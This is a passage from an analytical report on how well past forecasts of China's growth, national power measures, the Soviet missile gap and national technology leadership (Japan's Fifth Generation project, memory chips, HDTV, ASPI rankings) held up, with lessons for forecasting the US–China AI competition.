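| Growth slows to 7% | 7.00% | 105% | $18.3 trillion |
| Regression | 5.01% | 70% | $15.2 trillion |
| Growth falls to the world average | 2.00% | 27% | $11.4 trillion |
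| What happened | 5.7% | 79% | about $14 trillion |

China grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the regression predicted and 4.1 points slower than extrapolation did. Including 2024 lowers average growth only to 5.6%. The economy grew another 5% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China delivers on 2025 growth target, offering stability in an uncertain world* (2026). The growth per head comes from World Bank data in *Constant GDP per capita for China* (FRED, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis), and the rise in total output comes from the yearly rates in StatisticsTimes' *GDP Growth of China*.

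The regression's dollar forecast was too high. China's output in 2023 was $18.3 trillion, according to the data page *China*, or about $14 trillion in 2013 dollars, because American prices had risen by about 30% since 2013. The yuan had weakened, and prices had risen less in China than in the United States. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China* shows that dollar output per head barely changed from 2021 to 2023. Reaching $60 trillion by 2033 is now out of reach, since China's dollar output would have to grow by almost 16% a year from 2026.

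Pritchett and Summers were right that China's growth would slow a great deal. The sudden stop they warned of hasn't happened, though they did not call it the most likely outcome. Growth per head fell from 7.1% in 2013 to 5.7% in 2019, fluctuated during the pandemic and settled a little above 5%. Some of their other equations did worse than the one in the table. Those that adjusted for country size predicted about 3% a year for the first decade. One covering the full twenty years predicted 3.89%, which will be right only if growth per head averages less than 2% from 2024 to 2033.

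They had also criticised the IMF's forecast of 6.47% a year for 2014–18 because it allowed for too little regression to the mean. Actual growth was 6.4%. Over five years, economists who knew China did better than an equation that treated it like any other country. Longer official forecasts did worse. East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or Asiaphobia* (2014) reported that an Australian government paper projected total growth of 7% a year until 2025. Growth averaged 6.0% from 2013 to 2025. To meet the OECD's forecast of 6.6%, growth would now have to exceed 8% a year from 2024 to 2030.

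China is only one case, and the prediction was easy to meet. Pritchett and Summers gave their twenty-year prediction a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so growth from about 2% to 8% would have been compatible with an estimate of 5%. The outcome is strong evidence against extrapolation, but it does little to show whether the best estimate was 4%, 5% or 6%.

### Optimism in official forecasts

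Pritchett and Summers blamed most large forecasting errors on giving too much weight to recent growth. A broader study suggests that plain optimism matters at least as much. Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, collected ten-year forecasts that IMF and World Bank staff had made for 70 developing countries. They compared them with a regression on past growth, and the two sets of predictions for growth per head roughly followed these lines:

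staff forecast = 2.2 + 0.37 × past growth

regression = 1.26 + 0.31 × past growth

For a country that had grown at the sample average of 2.4%, the staff predicted 3.1% and the regression 2.0%. The gap was still 0.9 points for a country that had not grown at all, where extrapolation would produce almost no gap, and only 1.3 points for one that had grown 6%. This suggests that extrapolation was not the main problem. Ho and Mauro warn against separating the two causes so neatly, but they found that forecasters expected strong growth to continue and weak growth to turn into better-than-average growth.

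This comparison is only between forecasts, and the staff might have had good reasons for optimism, so Ho and Mauro also checked IMF forecasts for 188 countries against what happened. The median forecast was 0.07 points too high one year ahead and 0.34 points too high five years ahead, while the regression stayed within 0.1 points of the outcome. The IMF (2019) found that its ten-year-ahead forecasts of world growth were too high in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010, though that period began with a financial crisis. Hellwig (2018), in *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts*, concluded that the IMF's long-horizon forecasts were little better than a rule that uses no information.

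Ho and Mauro (2015) point out in *Prognosis* that forecasters are more optimistic about emerging economies than about rich ones, and most optimistic about recent fast growers. A crossover forecast compares a fast-growing challenger with a rich leader, so these errors don't cancel, and the predicted date tends to be too early. Ho and Mauro recommend that forecasters ask why a country will go on defying the average, rather than why it should slow down when nothing has changed.

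### An honest range at ten years

A forecaster who knows about a bias can subtract it, but the scatter around the forecast remains. Growth per head varies across countries with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Past growth explains at most 13% of the variation, so knowing it reduces the standard deviation to

2 × √(1 − 0.13) ≈ 1.9 points

If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends about 2.4 percentage points either side of the central forecast. For a country that has just grown 6% a year, Ho and Mauro give a much narrower range of 2.7% to 3.5%, with 95% probability. That range fits the average of many such countries, but growth in individual countries varies far more widely.

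China's output per head grew about 5.5% a year in the decade to 2024, so Ho and Mauro's regression gives 3.0% a year for the next ten years, with an 80% range of 0.6% to 5.4%. Over those ten years, output per head would rise 6% at the bottom of the range and 69% at the top. If China's population stays level, the American economy grows 2% a year, and prices and exchange rates don't alter the comparison, China's output at market rates would pass America's in about 2039 at the top of the range and never at the bottom.

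This range could reasonably be narrower for large, diversified economies, which are less exposed to wars and commodity prices than the typical country in the data. The central forecast may also be too low again, since the same regression would have predicted 4.3% for China in 2013, well below the outcome. However, the calculation leaves out all uncertainty about American growth and the dollar, which would widen the range. Nobody knows nearly enough to forecast a single crossover year without a range.

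Experts give wide ranges when asked for probabilities. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, surveyed economists and compared their answers with a statistical method based on slow movements in past growth. Their main estimate was that world output per head would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, which is much more uncertainty than earlier forecasts implied. Growth one standard deviation below that estimate would make the world about 2.4 times as rich in 2100 as in 2010, while growth one standard deviation above it would make the world about 17 times as rich. More data helps only a little. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, combined records for 113 countries going back as far as 1900, and their hundred-year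 projections were still very wide.

### What carries over to AI

A challenger whose growth rate regresses to the mean can still overtake the leader, depending on how much of the gap remains when its fast growth ends. Japan's growth faded before it caught up with the United States, but China's faded only after its GDP had passed that of the United States at purchasing power parity.

Countries' income rankings are also far more stable than their growth rates. Using changes in these rankings between 1960 and 2017, Müller and colleagues calculated that a country in the poorest quarter has more than a 75% chance of being in the poorer half 280 years later. Low persistence in growth therefore doesn't imply that the order of countries will change often.

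The lesson applies to anyone who extends a recent change in the AI gap between China and the United States ten years into the future, whichever country the change favors. A forecaster who expects America's share of new AI compute to keep rising needs a reason just as much as one who expects China to keep catching up.

The coefficient of 0.3 does not apply to AI. It comes from six decades of data on up to 142 countries, where growth tended to return to a world average of about 2%. AI has only two leading countries and a short record, and nobody knows what a normal growth rate for compute would be. A forecaster can still assume that the difference between the two countries' growth rates will shrink, but compute grows so fast that even a small remaining difference could change which country is ahead in 2036.

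## Projections of national power and military strength

Governments want to know how many soldiers, ships and missiles a rival will have, as well as how large its economy will be. Political scientists have tried to combine military strength and economic output into a single measure of national power. Forecasts of power are harder to score than forecasts of output, because people disagree about how to measure power even after the forecast date has passed.

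### Power transition theory and the date of parity

Much of the interest in when China will draw level with the United States comes from power transition theory, which the political scientist A.F.K. Organski introduced in his book *World Politics* (1958). Organski argued that near-equality between great powers is dangerous, whereas balance-of-power theorists had held that equality keeps the peace because neither side can expect to win. *Regional Challenge*, by Kugler and Tamen, describes his world as a pyramid. The dominant nation at the top makes the international rules and defends them with the help of its allies, but some of the great powers below it resent those rules. War becomes most likely when one of these dissatisfied powers has nearly caught up with the dominant nation. According to *U.S.–China Competition*, an attempt to update the theory, Organski held that this period begins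 when the challenger reaches 80% of the leader's strength.

Organski argued that rankings of national power change because countries industrialise at different times. In his account, a country grows slowly while it is poor, quickly while it industrialises, and slowly again once its economy is mature. A populous country that industrialises late should therefore pass a smaller one that started early, as Germany passed Britain.

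If the theory is right, the date of parity indicates when war is most likely. It also affects what each side should do before then, because the leader is in a better position to fight before parity and the challenger gains by waiting. A forecast that puts parity twenty years too early could lead a government to confront a rival that was not yet a threat.

The evidence for the theory is thin. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler found that war broke out in five of the ten periods when one leading power was overtaking another, and in none of the other periods. Ten is a very small sample. The theory explains the five peaceful cases by saying that the challenger was satisfied, but Lemke and Werner, who are sympathetic to the theory, thought it lacked an adequate measure of satisfaction (*Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, 1996). Without one, a supporter can explain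 any peaceful transition after the fact. Kim and Gates point out that Organski himself was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States (*Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, 2015). The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong expects intense rivalry until 2035 with a low risk of direct war, and thinks the contest will move increasingly to digital technology and AI (*China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, 2026).

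### Counting people, steel and soldiers

Anyone who wants to use the theory has to measure power first. The usual choice is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the political scientist J. David Singer and colleagues created in the 1960s and 1970s. It has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the latest edition of the data, covers 1816 to 2022. For each component, researchers calculate a country's share of the world total, and then they average the six shares:

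CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) ÷ 6

A country with a score of 1 would account for all of the world's people, steel, energy use and armed forces. The highest score in the data belongs to the United States in 1945, according to the documentation for *cow_nmc* in the software package peacesciencer.

On this index China passed the United States in 1995. By 2012 China had 21.8% of the world's capability and the United States had 13.9%. Steel accounted for almost seven percentage points of that gap, because China made about 46% of the world's steel that year and the United States about 6%. The index counts a tonne of cheap construction steel the same as a tonne of jet-engine alloy, and a poorly trained conscript the same as a submarine officer. None of its components measures technology, except to the extent that a country pays for it through its military budget, so the index favours large,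 poor countries.

A single wrong number can also badly distort the Correlates of War index of national capability. Because of a typing error, an early version of the data listed 15.2 million Russian soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million. When the project corrected the error, Russia's share of world capability fell from 11% to 5%.

America's position was strongest in the 1990s, but the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), taken literally, implies that those were the dangerous years, because it shows China drawing level with the United States and passing it. The Soviet government spent so heavily on its armed forces that the index also placed the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in the 1980s, shortly before the Soviet collapse. In *Assessing the Power of Nations* (2021), Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, who work within power transition theory, call CINC the least effective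 of the measures they compared.

Fisunoglu and colleagues prefer output multiplied by a score for political capacity, which depends on life expectancy and on how much tax a government collects compared with the most it could collect. By this measure China was close to parity with the United States in 2019, partly because America's score for political capacity had been falling. But a deliberate tax cut would also lower a country's score, though it hardly weakens a country the way losing an army would. Fisunoglu and colleagues also judge the measures largely by whether the rankings look right to specialists. This is a reasonable way to reject an index that ranks China first in 1995, but it can't show that a measure reveals anything specialists didn't already believe.

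### Output times output per head

The American political scientist Michael Beckley offered a better test in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He argued that total output and CINC count a country's gross resources but ignore the cost of feeding, policing and defending its people. A country with a billion poor farmers may have a large economy but little left over to use abroad. The historian Paul Kennedy made much the same point in 1987 about countries where people immediately consume most of what they produce.

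Beckley's measure of net power is simple:

net power ≈ output × output per head = output² ÷ population

Beckley checked the measure against the results of great-power disputes and wars over the past two centuries. The side with the higher score won roughly 70% of the disputes and nearly 80% of the wars, a better record than output alone or CINC achieved. A forecaster who gave the higher-scoring side an 80% chance in every war would have had a Brier score of about 0.16, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Beckley also examined four long rivalries in which the country with more gross resources lost: China against Britain, China against Japan, Russia against Germany, and the Soviet Union against the United States.

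Beckley's measure puts China much further behind America than output alone does. China has 66% of America's output at market exchange rates and about 4.1 times its population, so its net power is 0.66² ÷ 4.1, or about 11% of America's. To match America's net power, China would need about twice America's output. If China's economy grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than America's and neither population changed, China would match America's output in 17 years and its net power in 45.

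Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, used an index of many kinds of capability and a computer model called International Futures. They ran 29 scenarios with different assumptions about growth, fertility, military spending, trade, nuclear warheads and embassies. China passed the United States on the index before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. The scenarios aren't equally likely and all depend on the same model, so this result doesn't mean China has a 90% chance of passing the United States by then. Meisel explains in *It's the end of the world as we know it* that the aim was to define a range of outcomes, not to make point predictions.

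| Measure | When China draws level with the United States |
|---|---|
| CINC | 1995 |
| Output at purchasing power parity | about 2015 |
| Output weighted by political capacity | about 2019 |
| Index of Moyer and colleagues | early 2040s, in the most common scenarios |
| Output at market exchange rates | about 2043, if China grows 2.5 points faster |
| Output × output per head, at market exchange rates | about 2071, on the same assumption |

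The dates span 76 years, and three of them have already passed. Much of that range does not come from uncertainty about the future. If power transition theory depends on the date of parity, its users need to settle which measure is right before they argue about growth rates.

Beckley's measure also has problems. It counts the exchange rate twice because output appears in it twice. At purchasing power parity, China's net power is about 45% of America's, four times the figure at market rates. The formula further implies that China's power would double if its population halved and its output stayed the same.

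Some critics doubt that poverty is such a handicap. When Beckley first argued that China was not catching up, the political science blog Duck of Minerva replied that low incomes can also make armed forces cheaper to build, and that China's middle class of about 250 million people was nearly as large as the whole American population. Washington Monthly objected to his use of absolute gaps in income, arguing that a country with $30,000 a head can bully one with $1,000 much more easily than a country with $50,000 can bully one with $15,000, although the gap in dollars is larger in the second case. Fisunoglu and colleagues cite North Vietnam, which was much poorer than South Vietnam but mobilised its people more effectively. China was one of the poorest countries in the world when it fought the United States to a stalemate in Korea.

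Beckley's measure gets these wars wrong, among others, and he doesn't claim that it is always right. A more serious limit is that every measure rates the same side as stronger in most wars, so his measure's advantage comes from the minority in which they disagree. His test also uses the resources each side had at the time, so it doesn't show that anyone can forecast those resources ten years ahead.

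### The missile gap

Missiles are easier to count than national power is to measure, at least once they can be observed. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to project how many of these intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have, which they did in secret joint reports called National Intelligence Estimates.

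| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 about a year after the first entered service, expected in 1959; 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50 by mid-1961 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

The Soviet Union probably had four intercontinental missiles in September 1961. A year earlier, the US Army and Navy had projected about twelve times that number, and the Air Force about fifty times. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles by then, and about eighty shorter-range ones on submarines, so the missile gap favoured the United States.

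The agencies made these projections with very little evidence. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped in May 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The first successful spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and photographs from the next year showed almost no missile sites. Soviet planners had found their first missile too large and too slow to fuel, so they deployed a handful and waited for a better one.

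Where evidence was missing, forecasters relied on worst-case reasoning. The 1958 estimate gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could have if it chose to build them quickly, but politicians and journalists repeated it as a prediction. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the US defence secretary, told Congress that the newer figures were lower because they reflected what the Soviet Union would probably do. Critics accused the government of manipulating the figures to save money. For the government, a low estimate risked a surprise attack and a high one risked only wasted spending, so analysts had good reason to err upwards. Doing so may be sensible when deciding how many missiles to buy, but it produces badly calibrated forecasts.

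Institutional interests also shaped the estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles and bombers bought in response, had the highest estimate. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had the lowest. Analysts in each service may have been sincere, since the evidence was so poor that almost any figure was defensible. The services' interests explain why their estimates differed, but not which were most accurate. The Army and Navy came closest, though they were no less self-interested than the Air Force.

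American forecasters also underestimated Soviet forces at times. The Soviet Union built missiles rapidly in the 1960s, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter later showed that American projections for much of that decade were too low. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Analysts could count existing launchers in satellite photographs, but they could not tell from them whether the Soviet Union had decided to build more.

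### Paul Kennedy and American decline

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), Paul Kennedy argued from five centuries of history that a great power's military strength eventually follows its share of the world's production. In his view, leading powers take on commitments when they are richest, then struggle to pay for them as other economies grow faster. He called this "imperial overstretch" and thought the United States was at risk of it. He expected the country's relative decline to continue and advised its leaders to manage it so that it was slow and smooth.

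Kennedy expected Japan to keep gaining ground. He was more careful about the Soviet Union, describing deep economic problems but adding that these did not mean it was close to collapse. The Soviet Union dissolved four years later, and Japan's long stagnation began at about the same time. So two of the rivals he had used to measure America's decline fell back, for reasons that had little to do with America's strength.

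America's share of world output at market exchange rates was a little over a quarter in 1987 and is about a quarter in 2026. It declined, as Kennedy forecast, but so slightly that an ordinary change in the dollar's exchange rate could reverse the result. At purchasing power parity the share has fallen much further. The end of the Cold War let the United States halve its military spending as a share of output, from about 6% to 3%, which relieved the overstretch he had warned about. In 2002 Kennedy wrote that there had never been a disparity of power like the one between America and other countries.

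His chapter on the future also made a less well remembered projection, that China's economy would be far larger than any European country's by 2020 if it kept growing at 7 or 8% a year. China's economy was smaller than Italy's in 1987, but by 2020 it was nearly four times the size of Germany's, the largest in Europe.

### Global Trends

The US National Intelligence Council, which brings together the views of American intelligence agencies, publishes a long-range report called *Global Trends* about every four years. The reports are unclassified and the council consults widely with academics and foreign experts, so the reports are a fair sample of informed opinion at the time.

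The report for 2020, published in December 2004, compared the rise of China and India with that of Germany in the nineteenth century. It projected that by 2020 China's output would exceed that of every Western country except the United States, and that India's would have overtaken the European economies or be about to do so. The United States would lose some of its relative power but remain the most important country in every dimension of power. These projections were about right. China passed Germany in 2007, and India was roughly level with Britain and France in 2020.

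By November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, the council had become gloomier about the United States. In its report on 2025, it predicted a world of several major powers, in which the United States would still be the strongest but less dominant, even militarily. It also predicted that China would have the second-largest economy by 2025 if current trends continued. China reached that rank by 2010, fifteen years sooner. America's share of world output at market exchange rates rose slightly between 2008 and 2025, and the world now looks more like one with two major powers than one with several equal powers. Lind (2024) argues in *Back to Bipolarity* that China's rise has again produced a two-power world.

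The report for 2030, published in December 2012, went further and predicted that China would "probably" have the largest economy a few years before 2030. At purchasing power parity, China was passing the United States around the time the report was published. At market exchange rates, China would now need to grow about fourteen percentage points a year faster than the United States to pass it by 2029, so that version of the forecast has almost certainly failed. The report also forecast that Asia would have more power than North America and Europe combined by 2030, on an index of output, population, military spending and investment in technology. Including population favours Asia in such an index, as it favours China in CINC.

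The council used the International Futures model for several of these reports, and Moyer and colleagues used it for their own forecast. When both predict that China will overtake the United States, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts.

### China's rise to second place

The long-range forecasters were most successful about China. Organski wrote in 1958 that the United States would keep its leadership for at least the rest of the century but that it would "eventually pass to China" (quoted by Kugler and Tamen). The first half was correct. It took real insight to see China as the main long-term challenger at a time when many Americans were far more worried about the Soviet Union, and when China was extremely poor and about to enter a famine that killed tens of millions. China's share of world output rose from less than 2% in 1978 to over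 15%, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). *U.S.–China Competition* describes the Lowy Institute's 2023 index of power in Asia, in which China led in diplomatic influence and economic relationships and the United States led in the other six categories.

Organski looked for the country with the most people and assumed that its productivity would eventually rise. This method works well for identifying a challenger but gives little indication of when it will arrive. Because the prediction about productivity has no deadline, it can never be proven wrong. In the 1960s the political scientist Hans Morgenthau similarly warned that the United States would one day have to contain "the most powerful nation on earth", according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy. His forecast also had no deadline, so it could still prove correct sixty years later.

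Predictions about alliances did worse. In the 1960s Organski expected the United States and the Soviet Union to ally against China, but in the 1970s the United States sided with China against the Soviet Union. About fifty years after he wrote, World Politics Review's *A Second Tour Through the ‘Second World’* praised him for seeing that China's weight would push Russia towards the West, but Russia has come to depend on China since invading Ukraine in 2022.

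In the early 2000s, Kugler and Tamen wrote that the United States could never close the gap in population because birth rates in Asia were higher. For China, that difference had reversed by 2021, when Chinese women were having 1.2 children on average and American women 1.7. China's population began to shrink the next year. Kugler and Tamen also set political capacity aside, because nobody could predict it, and assumed that the major countries would stay intact. A similar forecast made in 1985 would have missed the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991.

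Some forecasters underestimated China's economy while it was still far behind America's. Harold Brown, a former US defence secretary, wrote in a letter to *Foreign Affairs* that it would be about a third the size of America's in 2020, even if it kept growing six percentage points a year faster. It was actually about 70% of the size. The council's 2008 report and Goldman Sachs's 2003 forecasts of Chinese growth were also too cautious. After 2010, when the country's fastest decade of growth had ended, the common error was to overestimate China. The council, Cebr and Goldman Sachs all expected it to overtake the United States at market exchange rates by about 2030.

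## Predictions of which country would lead a technology

A technology can change so much in ten years that a country's lead in the old version gives it little advantage in the new one, whereas forecasts of population or steel output concern things that stay much the same. Anyone who predicts which country will lead a technology also has to guess which form of it will succeed and whether it will matter as much as people expect.

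### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The closest forerunner of today's AI forecasts dates from October 1981, when the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. It called them the fifth generation, following four earlier generations of computers that ranged from vacuum-tube machines to those with densely packed chips. The new machines would understand speech and pictures, hold conversations, learn and make decisions. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the core of the method as logical inference from a store of knowledge. People would enter facts and rules, and the computer would work out what followed. The engineers chose Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and planned special hardware in which many processors would reason at the same time.

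Japan's Fifth Generation computer project began in 1982 with about 40 researchers, lent for three years by companies and national laboratories. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck visited that August and found a few small computers in the corner of a shared office. In *The fifth generation* (1984), they nonetheless predicted that even partial success would give Japan "distant leadership in conducting the world's information business". They also expected better-designed Japanese goods to dominate conventional markets. They gave no probability, writing only that the odds were better than they might seem.

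John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, made a more careful forecast in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He expected the parallel logic machines to succeed because building them was ordinary engineering, but he doubted that the project would make computers intelligent within ten years because that required discoveries that nobody could schedule. On a visit, he had asked who was working on common sense, his own subject, and learned that no one was.

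Governments paid more attention to the alarm. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) recalls that foreign delegations left the project's launch conference thinking Japan could become the world leader in computer products. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the US Defense Department spent about $1 billion over ten years on a new programme for intelligent systems, including self-steering tanks. The European Commission started the ESPRIT programme. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, which cost £350 million (about $530 million at the time). That was more than Japan spent on the Fifth Generation, though Alvey also covered chip-making and software engineering.

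Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). Its hardware and software reached the planned speed of 150 million logical inferences a second (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993, *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*). But its engineers built applications only as demonstrations, and Japan's computer makers lost interest in a system that depended entirely on Prolog, which few customers used. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone (New York Times, reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

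McCarthy was right on both counts. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong, because the project achieved the partial success they had stipulated but leadership didn't follow. Cheap general-purpose computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted machines built specially for logic. Many of the abilities the project promised eventually came from neural networks, which learn from examples and had little part in its plans. Someone who foresaw in 1982 that AI would become enormously important could still have been wrong about which method would succeed and which country would lead.

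Some historians object that the project never aimed at commercial leadership. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) describes it as basic research for the benefit of the international community. *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) treats it as the start of an AI arms race that lasted more than a decade, though Garvey notes in an earlier article that it included no plans for commercial products. This objection is a reasonable defence of the engineers, although the Japanese announcement also mentioned gaining "bargaining power" for the country. It makes the Western forecasters look worse, since they predicted market dominance from a project with no planned products.

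Officials who wanted to know whether Japan would win also had to ask people whose budgets depended partly on the answer. McCarthy observed that Western computer scientists were using Japan's project to spur on their own governments, and Feigenbaum led one of the research groups that stood to benefit from more American spending. Feigenbaum was sincere, though, and ten years later he published a frank account of the project's failings.

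Alvey had much the same result as the project it was meant to counter. Georghiou, who helped to evaluate it, recalls in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that it largely met its technical objectives, while the leading British companies, such as GEC and Plessey, kept losing ground. Few firms were willing or able to use the results. One team had to use British hardware, and participants compared this to driving a Trabant instead of a Ferrari.

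### Memory chips and television

Fear of the Fifth Generation was plausible because Japan had taken the lead in memory chips. American companies created the market for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in the early 1970s. By the late 1980s Japanese companies had nearly 80% of that market and about half of all semiconductor sales. Their chips had fewer defects, and their parent companies could keep investing through slumps. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, left the business in 1985.

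Many Americans expected Japan's lead in memory chips to spread. Companies then made more memory chips than any other kind, and they learned to produce finer circuits by making them. Those Americans reasoned that Japan, with the most practice, would soon make the best chips of every kind, then the best computers and finally the electronics in American weapons. A Pentagon advisory panel warned in 1987 that the armed forces would soon depend on foreign chips. In 1990 Charles Ferguson, an American technology analyst, argued in *Harvard Business Review* that America's small, specialised computer companies would lose to Japan's large industrial groups unless they formed similar alliances.

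Japan's lead in memory chips didn't last or spread as expected. Samsung of South Korea became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, using much the same methods as Japanese companies had used against the Americans. Buyers increasingly wanted cheap memory for personal computers, while Japanese companies had specialised in very durable chips for mainframes. Elpida, the last large Japanese DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2012. Meanwhile, Intel had concentrated on microprocessors, where customers paid for a particular design because their software ran on it. The United States regained first place in total semiconductor sales in 1993. Later, contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC let American companies lead in chip design without owning a factory.

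Within three years, Ferguson had changed his mind about what decided which country led, although the facts about Japanese factories had hardly changed. In *Computer Wars* (1993), he and Charles Morris argued that the winners would be companies that controlled a widely used design or standard, and most of those companies were American.

American policy makes this forecast harder to score. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that raised memory prices and promised foreign companies a larger share of the Japanese market, and from 1987 the US government helped fund Sematech, a manufacturing consortium. These measures may have helped American chipmakers recover. However, the higher prices also helped Samsung establish itself, and hardly anyone worried about Japan had been looking at South Korea.

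The American Electronics Association made a similar forecast about high-definition television. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, had worked on the technology since the 1960s and in 1986 proposed its system as a world standard. The association warned that if American companies missed this market, they would also lose much of their share in chips and personal computers, because television sets would need so many advanced components. In 1989 the Congressional Budget Office concluded that the market would probably be too small to have that effect.

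NHK had started so early that it committed itself to an analogue signal, which turned out to be the wrong technology. In 1990 an American company, General Instrument, showed that a fully digital signal could fit into an ordinary broadcast channel, which most engineers had thought was years away. In the New York Times story of June 1992, some engineers expected digital television to make the Japanese system obsolete, and they were right. The United States adopted a digital standard in 1996, and Japan ended its analogue high-definition broadcasts in 2007.

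But the better standard didn't bring back American television manufacturing. The South Korean company LG bought control of Zenith, the last big American television maker, in 1995, and Korean and Chinese companies now dominate the business. A forecast that "the United States will lead in high-definition television" would have been right only about the standard.

### Georgia Tech's High Tech Indicators

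Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to replace this kind of guesswork with a regular survey. According to Georgia Tech, they began in the mid-1980s, when the concern was which country would be the "next Japan". Every two or three years they scored up to 33 countries from 0 to 100, using trade and education statistics and experts' answers to a questionnaire.

One score, technological standing, measured current success:

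technological standing = (high-tech exports + electronics exports + experts' rating of present production) ÷ 3

The largest exporter scored 100 for exports, and other countries scored in proportion. To forecast future standing, the researchers averaged four more scores into an input score. National orientation covered whether government, business and culture favoured new technology. Socioeconomic infrastructure covered education, capital mobility and openness to foreign companies. Technological infrastructure covered scientists, training and computer purchases, and productive capacity covered skilled labour, local suppliers, managers and electronics output. Porter, Roessner and colleagues (2006) write in *High Tech Indicators* that they had expected the input score to predict a country's standing about 15 years later.

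Early results were encouraging. *Changes in National Technological Competitiveness* (Jin and Newman, 1999) found "intriguing relationships" between inputs in 1990 and 1993 and countries' standing in 1999. The figures in *High Tech Indicators* (Porter, Newman and colleagues, 2008) allow a longer test, from 1993 to 2007.

| Country | Input score, 1993 | Standing, 1993 | Standing, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
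| Japan | 83.6 | 90.8 | 66.0 |
| United States | 82.8 | 90.0 | 76.1 |
| Germany | 69.2 | 60.5 | 66.8 |
| South Korea | 60.1 | 28.7 | 44.4 |
| China | 45.1 | 20.7 | 82.8 |

China ranked 21st of 28 countries on inputs in 1993 and first on standing in 2007. Across all 28, standing in 2007 had a correlation of 0.67 with the 1993 input score and 0.76 with standing in 1993. A forecaster who ignored the inputs and assumed that standings would not change would therefore have done better than one who relied on them.

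Leaving out China raises the two correlations to 0.88 and 0.93. Both methods predicted the other 27 countries well but missed China's rise, which mattered most.

China's input score also rose too late to give much warning. Its standing nearly doubled between 1996 and 1999, from 22.5 to 44.2, while its input score rose only from 45.5 to 51.4. The input score made its large rise, from 55.7 to 68.0, between 2003 and 2005, when China's standing was already climbing steeply. Porter and colleagues admitted that results since 1987 "suggest refining that model". They thought that a change in a country's inputs might matter as well as their level, and that productive capacity and technological infrastructure had more influence in the short run. Productive capacity was closely correlated with standing in 2007, at 0.92, but this is partly because productive capacity includes electronics production and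 standing includes electronics exports.

The survey had about 12 usable responses per country in 2007, and the researchers discarded answers from people who differed greatly from their peers. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers when measuring the present, but in a forecast it could also remove the few people who had noticed something the others missed.

Porter and colleagues wrote that China's first place in 2007 partly reflected peculiarities of their indicators. An export total counts a laptop assembled in China from Korean, Japanese and American parts at its full value, and foreign-owned companies made most of China's high-tech exports at the time. The United States still ranked first on the 2007 inputs, with Japan second and China ninth. Fifteen years later China was by far the largest exporter of high-tech goods, so a forecast based on those inputs would have underestimated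 it again.

### Ranking countries technology by technology

A national average can hide large differences between fields. Pennisi reported in *Surveys Fail To Achieve Consensus On Global Technology Leadership* that in 1988 the US Congress gave the Defense Department four months to choose about twenty technologies crucial to national security and assess where the United States stood in each. The department's 1989 plan placed Japan ahead in parts of several, including robotics and compound semiconductors. Other government offices, companies and academics were producing their own rankings, and many observers told Pennisi that most of these surveys were more confusing than informative.

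The rankings could disagree even when all the panels had their facts right, because they could be comparing different things. One panel might compare laboratories and another products on sale, and a military panel would care about radar components that a trade association ignored. By listing a technology, a panel also implicitly predicted that it would be important. Japan did become the leading maker of industrial robots, but superconductors that work at relatively high temperatures, which caused great excitement in the late 1980s, have still not created a large industry.

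The best-known current ranking comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. For each technology, ASPI divides credit for the most-cited 10% of papers among countries according to where the authors work. The United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–07 and China in three, but in 2019–23 China led in 57 and the United States in seven. An update in December 2025 covered 74 technologies and put China first in 66.

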